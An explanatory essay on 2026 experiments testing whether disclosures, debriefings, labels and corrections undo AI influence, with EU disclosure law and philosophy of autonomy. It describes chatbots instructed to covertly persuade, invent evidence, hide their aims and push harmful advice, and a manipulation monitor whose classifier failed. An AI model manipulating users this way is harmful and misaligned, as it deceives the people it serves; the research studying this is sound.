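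In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Some wrote unaided. Others saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from the language model GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favor testing, and could accept one by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but had no autocomplete. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of people with autocomplete who never accepted a suggestion.

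The second experiment tested whether telling people that the suggestions were biased would reduce their influence. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Participants' attitudes moved from their earlier positions toward the suggestions, while a control group's did not move. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did debriefing others immediately afterwards.

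This experiment had all three groups needed to calculate the share of the shift that people retained, and the result implies a share close to 100%. Williams-Ceci says in Dolan's article that neither step "made any dent" in the shift, but also that disclosure "didn't reliably reduce" it. The second statement is more cautious and closer to what a finding of no significant difference can support.

A rough calculation suggests that the experiment is good evidence against a large benefit from debriefing but not against a small one. This assumes four equal groups of about 274 people and a standard deviation of one point in individual changes in attitude. The difference between the groups with and without a debriefing would then have a margin of error of about 0.17 points. If the suggestions moved people by half a point, as in the first experiment, finding no difference at all would still be compatible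 with a debriefing that removed a third of the shift. The experiment would have had a better than 80% chance of detecting a debriefing that removed half of it.

What the debriefing revealed also matters. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the team told people to be careful because "the AI is going to be (or was) biased". The firefighter participants learned more, because their experimenters admitted to inventing the evidence. A biased assistant can suggest true and reasonable arguments. Someone who learns about the bias knows that she saw mostly one side but has no particular claim to reject.

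She may also think that the bias didn't affect her, and so see no reason to revise her opinion. Most people who saw the biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking. The students in the firefighter experiments also said that the invented cases had little to do with their opinions. A stronger debriefing could show her the opinion she gave weeks earlier next to the one she gives now.

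### Why the shift might survive

Williams-Ceci names three possible explanations for the shift and says that the experiments were not designed to distinguish between them. One is *cognitive dissonance*, in which people adjust the attitude they report to match what they have written. Another is *self-perception*, in which people infer their own attitude from their essay, much as they would infer a stranger's. The last is *biased scanning*, in which writing with the suggestions makes one side's arguments easier to recall, so people think of those arguments when asked for their opinion.

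The effect of disclosure should depend on which of these explanations is right. If dissonance causes the shift, learning about the bias should help, because the writer can blame the tool for what she wrote. It should also help if she inferred her attitude from her essay, because the essay is now poor evidence of what she thinks. But if the shift comes from the arguments in her head, disclosure should do little, because she still remembers them and has not heard the other side.

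The debriefing's failure therefore fits biased scanning best. The evidence is limited, though, because the other two predictions depend on people accepting that the tool shaped their essays. Most participants denied being influenced, and people who regard every sentence as their own have no reason to excuse or discount what they wrote.

The results for people who never accepted a suggestion also seem to support biased scanning, since their essays contained none of the AI's text. But these people chose not to accept any, so they may have differed from the others in other ways, and they could have put the AI's ideas into their own words. The weaker effect of the list is evidence against biased scanning, because if people only needed to have the arguments in mind, reading them on a list should have worked about as well. Timing might explain the difference, because a suggestion appears just when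 the writer is looking for her next point, while a list is easy to skim.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, describes how someone could be influenced without noticing. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could evaluate only the ideas the assistant offered. The paper connects this with research on self-persuasion, which finds that people are influenced more by arguments they produce or develop themselves, especially if they feel in control of their decisions. The study was not strictly causal, so it supports this explanation but does not establish it.

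If the explanation is right, a writer can truthfully say that she judged every idea on its merits, because the bias was in which ideas the assistant showed her. Learning that the assistant was biased would then hardly help her correct her views unless she also learned what it had left out.

The 2026 experiments measured only short-term effects, as did an earlier study of biased writing assistants by Naaman's team, so they don't show how long the shift lasts. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reported that the team was investigating what caused the shift and how long it persisted. The earlier study gave some reason to doubt that haste was the cause, because even people who spent several minutes on their paragraphs wrote heavily influenced statements.

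A delayed test could find that the change in attitude has faded or that it has lasted. After a few weeks, writers should find the suggested arguments harder to recall, which would weaken an attitude that depends on them. But the attitude could also outlast the arguments, and a writer who has decided that she opposes fracking might forget the debriefing too.

### Rebutting what the AI claimed

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used a much more extensive correction. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with an AI system that argued for or against it. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form mentioned that information in the study might be inaccurate.

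People who had heard the case for the theory then received a two-stage correction. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. Then they talked to a new AI that had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions. It rebutted each false claim. They rated the theory again only after both stages.

The table gives average changes from people's initial ratings in the first two experiments. The first used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version.

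| Conversation | First experiment (1,092 people) | Second experiment (814 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| AI argued for the theory, then correction | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| AI argued against the theory | −12.1 | −12.9 |

Every group in the experiments had a persuasive conversation, because earlier studies had found almost no change in people who talked to an AI about something else. With the initial ratings as the control, the share retained is about −0.4 in the first experiment and −0.3 in the second. Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the effect of the misleading conversation.

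That fairly describes where people ended up, but it doesn't show that the misleading conversation had stopped influencing them. The second AI also gave people evidence against the theory, which would probably have lowered their belief even if nobody had misled them. The people who heard only the case against the theory show roughly how much. In the first experiment, they finished 12.1 points below their initial ratings, while people who had first heard the case for it finished 5.8 points below. The gap of 6.3 points is 46% of the original 13.6-point effect. In the second experiment, the gap was 9.7 points, or 82% of that experiment's original effect.

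These percentages probably overstate what remained, because the correcting AI may have been less persuasive than the AI that argued against the theory. The correcting AI only had to rebut false claims, while the other was trying to make the strongest possible case and was allowed to invent evidence. But the comparison shows that a correction can bring people below their starting point while the earlier conversation still affects them.

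### Arguments or only an admission?

Participants did not rate the theory between the two stages, so the experiments can't show how much the written admission achieved without the rebuttal. The writing study suggests that an admission alone may do little, but its participants had learned only of a bias and were giving opinions on policy, while those in the conspiracy experiments learned of probable falsehoods and were judging a factual claim. Either of these differences, or the rebuttal, could explain why only the correction in the conspiracy experiments worked. The 2017 meta-analysis of misinformation experiments gives some independent support to the idea that the rebuttal mattered, because it found that detailed corrections worked better than simple ones.

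In the fourth conspiracy experiment, people who had heard the case *against* the theory also talked with the correcting AI, and their belief in the theory stayed lower afterwards. If people simply rejected whatever the first AI had told them, this group should have moved back toward the theory. The content of the correction therefore seems to have mattered, although the correcting AI may also have found fewer false claims to rebut in this group.

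*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing the effect of an admission alone. The experiment was mainly about disclosures during a conversation, but at the end the researchers told all 488 participants that their AI adviser had used manipulative tactics and what its hidden aim was. Participants then judged the quality of the advice again and said whether they planned to act on it. They did not re-rate the belief the adviser had tried to change, so the experiment can't show whether the admission reversed it.

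Rebutting false claims also has a limit, because much of what misled people was accurate. In the first conspiracy experiment, only about a quarter of the checkable claims supporting the theories were clearly false. In the third, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments, and it still raised belief by 4.6 points. It could do this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. To address this, a correction would have to supply the missing context. So would a correction for a writing assistant that suggests reasonable arguments for one side only.

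The method also depends on the correcting AI seeing everything the first AI said and the instructions behind it, information that people outside a laboratory rarely have. But the correcting AI did not have to be the more capable system. Costello and colleagues report that in the fourth experiment, GPT-4o again reversed the effect when it corrected what newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 had argued.

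Some of the improvement may reflect the setting. Participants had just confirmed that they had probably seen false claims, and they gave their final rating straight after a conversation about those claims. They may have wanted to be consistent with what they had confirmed, as in the debriefing that Clayton and colleagues designed. Participants also weren't tested again later. In 2024, Costello and two colleagues reported durable reductions in conspiracy beliefs after conversations with an AI, so a correction of this kind might last. But their experiment tested beliefs people already held, so we can't tell from it whether a belief that one AI has created and another has corrected will return.

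### Keeping a book after learning that it was sponsored

The e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues tested whether people stand by a choice. Their 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, each picked a book from a catalog of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance.

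A search engine that listed sponsored books first barely changed this. A chatbot instructed to promote them tripled it. In one group, the chatbot promoted them just as hard, but participants learned beforehand that it would do so and saw the word "Sponsored" beside each promoted book. In another group, the researchers instructed the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

Participants then chose between their book and one dollar, before and after a debriefing about the experiment's purpose and the sponsored books. The last column gives the fall in the number of people keeping their book, as a percentage of those who had initially kept it.

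| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Kept their book before debriefing | Kept it after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% | 4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% | 11% |
| Chatbot that persuaded | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% | 14% |
| Chatbot that persuaded, with labels | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% | 13% |
| Chatbot that persuaded covertly | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% | 14% |

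Salvi and colleagues predicted no change but found a small one, and they conclude that participants largely stood by the choices the chatbot had steered. The test should have been fairly sensitive to a loss of interest in the book, because nearly everyone in a pilot preferred two dollars to their book. Most people who turned down one dollar therefore probably valued the book at less than two. If the debriefing had lowered that value by a dollar, almost all of them would have taken the dollar.

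But people could choose only between their book and the dollar, not between their book and another one. Suppose the chatbot talked a reader into a sponsored thriller when she would otherwise have picked a crime novel. When she learns this, she wishes she had the crime novel, but she keeps the thriller because it is still worth more than a dollar to her. The experiment would not detect that her preference between the two books had completely reverted. It also can't detect a change of mind in the 60% or more of each group who had already taken the cash.

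The relative falls are also hard to interpret because they include people who picked books that nobody had promoted. In the group with the openly persuasive chatbot and no labels, about 41 people in every 100 picked a sponsored book because of the persuasion, assuming 20 would have done so anyway. If these 41 were as likely as everyone else to keep their book, about 15 of them kept it at first. The total number of keepers then fell by about five. If all five came from those 15, a third of the 15 gave up their book, compared with 14% of all keepers.

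Results from the other groups suggest that not everyone who gave up their book had been steered to it. The covert chatbot steered only half as many people, yet the number who kept their book fell by the same amount. When the chatbot merely showed sponsored books first, it steered about seven people in 100. By the same reasoning, only two of them would have kept their book, but the total number of keepers fell by three. These numbers are small, and the differences could be due to chance. Still, some people probably gave up a book they had chosen freely because they disliked having been part of a manipulation. Salvi and colleagues also attribute the fall to *reactance*, the resistance people show when they feel somebody is trying to control them.

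The labels did little to stop people from picking sponsored books, lowering the proportion who did by 5.7 percentage points (95% interval from a fall of 12.6 to a rise of 1.1). Measured from the 20% expected by chance, about 86% of the chatbot's effect remained, with an interval from roughly 70% to all of it.

The debriefing had the same effect on this group as on the others, although the researchers had told its members about the promotion from the start. Reactance to hidden sponsorship can't easily explain the effect on this group. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the way the chatbot talked, and that they learned something new from the debriefing because it presented the whole experiment as a study of manipulation. Only 40% of the group reported noticing any bias in the recommendations, which fits this explanation.

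Telling people which books were sponsored might not undo the chatbot's influence, because it may have steered them by making the other books less appealing. The chatbot praised sponsored books, but its praise did not predict people's choices. People picked sponsored books more often when it had added discouraging caveats to its descriptions of the other books or had made them sound dull. The researchers did not vary these tactics experimentally, so the tactics may not have caused the choices. If they did, a reader who learns that the thriller she chose was sponsored has a reason to doubt the praise for it, but she may still think the crime novel she passed over is slow. To find out which book she now prefers, researchers would need to give her a fair description of the crime novel and let her choose again.

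## Do labels and warnings given before or during an AI exchange work better?

The main European rules on AI disclosure require it before or during an exchange, not after. For chatbots, they mostly require telling people that they are talking to an AI, not what the AI is trying to achieve. In an experiment run just before the chatbot rule took effect, a notice that only identified the chatbot as an AI made no measurable difference to persuasion. Adding the chatbot's aim and instructions to the notice halved the chatbot's persuasive effect.

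### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice must be clear and appear by the start of the first interaction, so a line in the terms and conditions is not enough. One prominent notice will usually do, but companies will probably need to add reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or AI companionship.

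Companies can leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that she is dealing with AI. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly, because people who know that chatbots exist may still fail to recognize one. It says the chatbot rule does not cover text autocomplete, which does not interact directly with people. The biased writing assistant in the previous section would therefore not need this notice, and even a warning about its bias made no detectable difference.

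Article 50 also covers *deepfakes*, which are images, sound or video made or altered with AI that could pass as genuine. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make one must label it in a way that people can notice without special tools. Works that are obviously artistic or satirical need only a less intrusive notice. The duty doesn't apply to people who make deepfakes for purely personal purposes or to platforms that only distribute them. Deepfakes made before August don't need to be labelled retroactively. Companies must also build machine-readable marks into AI-generated content. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks, so all of Article 50 now applies.

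The EU requires more information from political advertisers. Under Regulation 2024/900, which took full effect on 10 October 2025, a political advertisement must carry a label and show who paid for it and how much it cost. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, advertisers that target a specific audience must also disclose which one. The notice must also identify the election the advertisement is linked to (Euronews, 2025). The rules apply in any medium and wherever the sponsor is based, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025). But Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, who ran the experiment on chatbot notices, write that the rules do not govern AI chatbots.

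A voter who sees a paid advertisement can therefore find out who is behind it and whom they wanted to reach. If she discusses the same policy with a campaign's chatbot, Article 50 generally entitles her to learn only that it is a chatbot. The European Commission says that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must also disclose whom they are acting for.

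### What people learn from an AI label

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared the two kinds of disclosure in the last week of July 2026. Each of 1,500 UK adults rated their support for one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and rated their support again. Everyone learned that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The researchers had told the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

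| Notice shown before and during the conversation | People | Average rise in support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| Label saying that the content was AI-generated | 494 | 13.1 points |
| Same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

The label's estimated effect on persuasion was almost exactly zero (90% interval about −2 to 2 points), so it prevented at most about a sixth of the chatbot's usual effect. The fuller notice reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with no notice (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2), so it prevented between a third and three-quarters of the effect.

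People noticed the label, since 98% of those shown it remembered it. But they learned almost nothing new from it, because 98% or 99% of people in every group said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Of the people who saw no label, 30% wrongly remembered seeing one.

Because nearly everybody already knew they were talking to an AI, the experiment can't show whether a label would reduce persuasion among people who had mistaken the chatbot for a human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an earlier experiment in which a conversation was about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human. If that result holds generally, a label would do little to reduce persuasion even among people who hadn't known they were talking to an AI. The EU rule has other aims, such as helping people judge how far to trust a chatbot, but here the label didn't measurably change how warmly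 people felt toward the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

People who read the fuller notice were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and they reported arguing back more. They also found the conversation more manipulative, though they were no angrier than the others. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so they had not simply stopped taking part. Outside an experiment, some people would read such a notice and close the window, but participants here could not because they had to complete two rounds of messages.

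The notice quoted the position the chatbot would argue for, its method of persuasion, and its instruction to hide its goal. The experiment tested these only together. That matters for policy because a campaign that had to publish its instructions would have little reason to include the last one, so its notice would lack the line that may have hurt the chatbot's persuasiveness most. The result also doesn't show that people ended up with more accurate views. If the chatbot's arguments were good, some people probably discounted arguments they should have accepted.

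Announcing an AI's aim does not always help this much either. Telling the e-book shoppers in the previous section that their chatbot would promote sponsored titles made little difference to what they picked.

### Pointing out manipulation during the conversation

Smith and colleagues built an interface called DISARM that comments on a chatbot's replies as they arrive. In their experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics. The researchers had given the chatbot a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. Each participant wrote seven to ten messages, and 238 of them used DISARM.

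The disclosures began after the chatbot's third reply, with a notice in the middle of the screen saying that the chatbot could be manipulative and that its latest reply applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. From then on, a small tag marked every manipulative reply, including earlier ones. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed how the tactic might be affecting the participant and what hidden aim it might serve.

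Without DISARM, people moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 toward the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points with DISARM, a 78% reduction. The interval around the difference ranges from a reduction of about half the shift to all of it. Confidence in their answers rose equally in both groups, so DISARM did not work by making people unsure of everything.

The interface's success is consistent with the AI label's failure. When Smith and colleagues tested an early version on 12 people, the chatbot's manipulation was often so obvious that participants had little interest in the explanations. The researchers made the manipulation subtler for the main experiment, where the interface could reveal more.

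But DISARM's labels relied on information that ordinary users don't have. Before writing each reply, the chatbot had to plan which tactic and hidden aim to use, if any, and the interface took its labels from that plan. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently labeled 100 replies, and their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. When an AI classifier labeled the same replies, its agreement with the two researchers was between 0.01 and 0.11. Smith and colleagues gave up on the classifier and describe building a reliable one as an open problem.

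A better model might agree with the researchers more often, but the researchers' disagreement with each other is harder to fix. If two people who know the list of tactics often can't agree on whether a reply flatters or pressures the reader, there is no firm standard for judging a classifier. The classifier's mistakes could also do harm, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when an interface wrongly flags honest advice, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot.

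People's messages give some idea of how they used the disclosures. About 41% of the messages in the DISARM group showed no resistance. In another 28%, people disputed the substance of the advice, for instance by asking for sources or explaining why it didn't suit them. They challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. People who resisted less tended to move further toward the chatbot's aim, but they may have resisted less because they already found the advice convincing.

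### Confessions that viewers know are fake

DISARM pointed to particular phrases and explained what was wrong with them. A deepfake label discredits the whole video, and it should be easier to act on because a fabricated confession is no evidence of guilt. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested such labels in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people.

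In the first two experiments, participants watched a video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Control groups watched a version in which background noise drowned out the incriminating words. In the third experiment, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess that she had been caught eating meat. Some participants read beforehand that the video had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The table shows the percentage of people who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

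| Experiment | Confession inaudible | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, warned | Knew about deepfakes and thought this was one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe (first) | 12.0% | Not tested | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| Bribe (second) | 10.4% | 86.5% | 47.1% | 44.7% |
| Eating meat | Not tested | 87.5% | 56.0% | 50.0% |

The second experiment had all the groups needed to estimate how much of the video's effect remained despite the warning. Based on these percentages, (47.1 − 10.4)/(86.5 − 10.4), or about 48%, of the effect remained. Based on participants' ratings of Carter's guilt on a seven-point scale, about 37% remained. Both estimates are imprecise because each of the three groups had only 34 to 48 people.

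Disbelief in the warning can't easily explain the result. The last column covers people who received a warning and said they thought the video was fake, and about half of them still relied on the video. (In the second experiment, the column also includes people who read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.) However, the researchers counted "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" answers together, so some of these people may have been far from certain.

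Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setup is another possible explanation. Carter and his story were both invented, and participants were told that the video was fake within that story. Some may have lost track of what was supposed to be fake. Others may have judged Carter as they would a film character, who can be guilty in the story even though the film is fiction. Participants' written explanations showed no sign of such confusion, but the experiments can't rule it out. Participants also knew almost nothing about Carter apart from the video, whereas someone who sees a flagged deepfake of a real politician has other information about him.

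The general warning lowered people's ratings of Carter's guilt almost as much as the specific warning did, even though it did not make them more likely to think the deepfake was fake. It also lowered the ratings when the video was genuine. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings, which may lead people to distrust video altogether. The specific warning carries a similar risk if someone misuses it, because it also made people more likely to think a genuine video was fake.

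A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people would rely less on a deepfake if they also had a reason to distrust the person in it. In two experiments with 1,250 people each, participants read about a hit-and-run accident. All except a control group then watched a deepfake in which a woman said she had seen a politician driving the car. In both experiments, a warning made people less sure that the politician was guilty, but they still thought him guiltier than the control group did.

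In the first experiment, the researchers gave the woman either a British or an Indian accent, expecting British participants to find the Indian accent less credible. Participants instead found the Indian-accented video more reliable, perhaps because they could more easily hear flaws in an artificial voice with a familiar accent. In the second, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but the warning made a bigger difference when the witness seemed respectable, probably because people had believed her more to begin with. Together, the warning and the attack on her character removed only about half of the video's effect.

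The woman's character mattered to people who had read that the video was fake, even though her honesty has no bearing on whether the accusation is true if she never made it. The warning described the content only as "likely to be false", so participants could reasonably allow for the chance that the video was real. By the calculation used earlier for retractions, someone who thought the warning had an even chance of being wrong could reasonably keep half of the effect. The experiments don't show how many participants doubted the warning that much.

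### Why prevention is not reversal

The notices that worked best reached people before the influence or partway through it. Suppose a voter's support for a policy starts at 50 points. On average, the chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* would raise it to about 63 without a notice and to about 56 if the voter read the full notice first. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a voter read the notice after reaching 63. She might fall back to 56, stay at 63, or drop below 50 out of annoyance.

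The notice would probably have less effect if she saw it after the exchange. She would have to recall the arguments she had already accepted and judge them again, without being told which ones were weak. But by then somebody can also tell her exactly which claims were false, and the large correction in the conspiracy experiments depended on such specific information.

DISARM falls between the two cases because its first notice came after three replies. Some of the reduction may have come from people giving up beliefs they had already begun to form. Participants did not rate their belief at that point, so the experiment can't separate that effect from resistance to the later replies.

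A debriefing at the end of the same experiment revealed the chatbot's aim, allowing a rare comparison of early and late disclosure. People who had not used DISARM became more critical of the advice after the debriefing, but they still viewed it 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations more favorably than people who had used DISARM and learned the aim early.

This is limited evidence about reversal. DISARM users had also seen each tactic pointed out, so they had more information as well as getting it sooner. The other participants had given their first ratings only minutes earlier and may have wanted to seem consistent. Participants also re-rated only the advice, not the belief itself. A better test would randomly assign people to read the same notice before or after the conversation, and compare both groups with people who never read it.

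### What a law would need to require

A law based on these experiments would have to make companies disclose a persuasive chatbot's purpose as well as the fact that it is AI. Regulation 2024/900 provides part of a model, because it makes advertisers identify themselves and the audience they target, but those disclosures might not be enough. All the participants in the UK experiment knew that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the chatbot, and those who learned nothing more about its aims still moved by about 13 points. The shift was smaller among participants who also read the chatbot's instructions.

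Companies would write these notices themselves, and a campaign could say its chatbot helps people explore a policy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit. An auditor would need to compare the notice with the instructions the chatbot received. For online political advertisements, the European Commission launched a pilot version of a public repository on 12 October 2026 that records who paid, how much they spent and whether they used personal data for targeting. A comparable register of chatbot instructions would let journalists and researchers check the notices too.

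Even an honest notice can cover only aims that somebody has written down. Smith and colleagues point out that training can also lead a chatbot to steer people without anyone telling it to, for example when developers reward agreeable answers. To use something like DISARM against this influence, a regulator would need to detect it reliably in the conversation itself, which the classifier failed to do. Requiring companies to share their chatbots' internal plans would help only if those plans accurately described what the chatbots were doing.

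Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that labels are not enough to counter deepfakes and suggest that regulators consider removing or prohibiting harmful videos. Their results support the conclusion about labels better than the suggestion of removal, which they did not test. The study's invented setting may also have exaggerated how much influence remains after a warning. Removal would also depend on identifying deepfakes correctly, and mistaking a real video for a deepfake would take down genuine evidence.

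None of these measures would help someone whom a chatbot has already persuaded. Article 50 requires disclosure by the start of the interaction, but it does not require companies to contact people later if the chatbot turns out to have misled them. To reverse the influence, a law would have to make companies keep records of what their chatbots told people and send corrections that address the specific claims.

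## Does a preference that survives disclosure count as the person's own?

Suppose a woman who likes a brand of bottled water learns that an advertiser showed her its logo beside mountain lakes to make her like it, and she still likes it as much as before. She might endorse her preference for reasons she has found since, such as the taste. She might not endorse it and wish it would go away. Or she might be unable to tell whether she endorses it, because she can think of reasons but suspects they only seem good because she already likes the water. She could give the brand the same rating in all three cases, so a rating scale can't distinguish them.

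The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by motives that a person takes as her own and that did not come from manipulation. Usually a motive meets both requirements or neither. If an advertiser manipulates a woman into liking a product and she endorses that liking, it meets only the first requirement, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for autonomy.

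### Brandt's test

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, proposed in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that people can criticize a desire by exposing it to facts. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* describes the procedure, which Brandt called *cognitive psychotherapy*. The person repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Nobody may sway her with prestige, value-laden language, rewards or relaxation techniques, because Brandt wanted only facts and logic to have an effect. He defined a desire as irrational if it would not survive this procedure, and as rational otherwise.

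A debriefing is a much weaker treatment than Brandt's. The experimenter usually states the facts once, and participants may defer to her authority, an influence Brandt excluded. So whether a liking survives a debriefing does not establish whether it would pass Brandt's test.

Brandt expected many implanted desires to fail. Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Brandt thought people learn desires by association and can unlearn them in similar ways, for instance by reminding themselves how a thing differs from others they like. His examples included desires that come from misleading advertising or cultural bias rather than from experience of the thing itself. Someone may dislike a low-prestige job she has never done but would find satisfying. He thought her dislike would disappear if she thought accurately about the job often enough. By the same reasoning,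 the woman should lose her special liking for the water if she often reminds herself that it has nothing to do with the lake.

The claim that thinking about a desire's origins would remove it is a psychological prediction, and the evidence for it is weak. Conditioned likings have survived extinction in some experiments and weakened in others. Piper also doubts the prediction. A man who wants to be rich because he grew up poor may think about his childhood and feel proud of how far he has come, which could strengthen the desire.

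Brandt accepted that some desires would survive only because people had learned them so early and so firmly. His definition counts these desires as rational. Sennett considers this a serious mistake, because a compulsive eater's desire would also count as rational if he fully understood the danger to his health and still couldn't stop. He suggests dividing desires into three groups instead of two. Facts would change the irrational ones, create or strengthen the rational ones, and have no effect on the non-rational ones. If the woman's liking for the logo didn't respond to facts at all, it would be non-rational, which seems a better description than Brandt's "rational".

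Part of the disagreement is over the word "rational". Brandt said that by calling a desire rational he meant only that it is not irrational to have it, not that a person without it would be making a mistake. On that reading, if a liking passes his test, the facts give no grounds to criticize it. This modest claim may well be true of liking a logo, but it is harder to accept for the compulsive eater, because the facts about his health seem to count against what he wants even if they don't change it.

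A further objection, raised by David Velleman in 1988, is that the same facts can be represented in more than one way, and a person's desires may respond differently to each. The woman could picture an executive flicking through photographs of lakes until he found one that would influence her, or she could read a table showing how much such photographs change ratings. Both would be accurate, but the first might put her off the water while the second might leave her liking unchanged. Brandt's instruction to represent the facts vividly doesn't specify which to use. A defender could require a desire to survive every accurate representation, but very few would. Some people go off honey after picturing how bees make it, which hardly shows that liking honey is irrational.

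### Is endorsement enough?

Brandt's test concerns how the facts would affect a desire. Philosophers who ask whether a desire is a person's own have mostly considered instead whether she endorses it or how she came to have it, and they use more drastic cases than bottled water. A much-discussed one comes from a 1995 book by Alfred Mele. *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (McKenna, 2012) quotes Mele's later retelling.

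Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he fails to persuade her, he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth is surprised by her new enthusiasm and concludes that her old life must have grown stale. She reflects carefully on her values, finds that they support her new way of living, and embraces it.

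Harry Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own if she is wholeheartedly behind it and it fits well with the rest of her mind, so Beth's history doesn't matter. He applied this even to someone who has been given an entirely new character by a manipulator. He argued that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it makes no difference whether they are natural forces or another person's plans.

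Suppose the dean now confesses to Beth. On Frankfurt's view, her love of philosophy remains hers if she still has no reservations about it, but it may stop being hers if the confession gives her some. Disclosure therefore matters only through its effect on what she endorses. The same applies to the woman and her water. Her liking for the brand is her own if she thinks about the advertiser and is still happy to like it, but not if she wishes she could be rid of the liking.

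The obvious objection is that Beth's endorsement is not an independent check, because the brainwashers produced it along with the values it endorses. Robert Kane made the same point about Walden Two, the community in a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. The community's founder has conditioned its members since childhood to want only what they can have. They are entirely satisfied with themselves, but Kane denied that their wills are their own, because other people created their purposes.

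McKenna has not committed himself to Frankfurt's view, but he argues that such cases don't refute it. He imagines a god who creates a thirty-year-old woman, Suzie Instant, in a moment. She has normal abilities, settled values and false memories of a childhood. The god also creates Suzie Normal as a single cell, and she grows up in the usual way and reaches exactly the same state of mind at thirty. If Suzie Normal acts freely when she follows her values, McKenna thinks it would be arbitrary to deny this of Suzie Instant just because she was created in a moment. If so, a person's present state seems to be enough for acting freely, and Beth's present state is as good as Suzie's.

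He also tries to explain why people hesitate to call Beth free. The dean wronged her terribly, and we may worry that calling her free would excuse him, although it wouldn't. Ann, unlike Beth, also deserves credit for becoming the person she is, so the two differ even if both now act freely.

These arguments are about whether Beth is morally responsible for what she does, and they apply only partly to whether a value is her own. McKenna's last point suggests a reason to treat the two questions separately. If Ann made herself into a devoted philosopher and Beth did not, it is natural to say that Ann's devotion is more her own than Beth's is, whether or not both women are responsible for how they spend a Saturday.

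Frankfurt's view also has trouble with desires that people don't endorse. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) defends an alternative on which people can recognize that they fall short of who they would like to be and still regard their shortcomings as their own. A man who wishes he were less envious usually still thinks of the envy as his. If this is right, the woman who regrets liking the water can't disown that preference merely by disapproving of it.

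### Would she have resisted?

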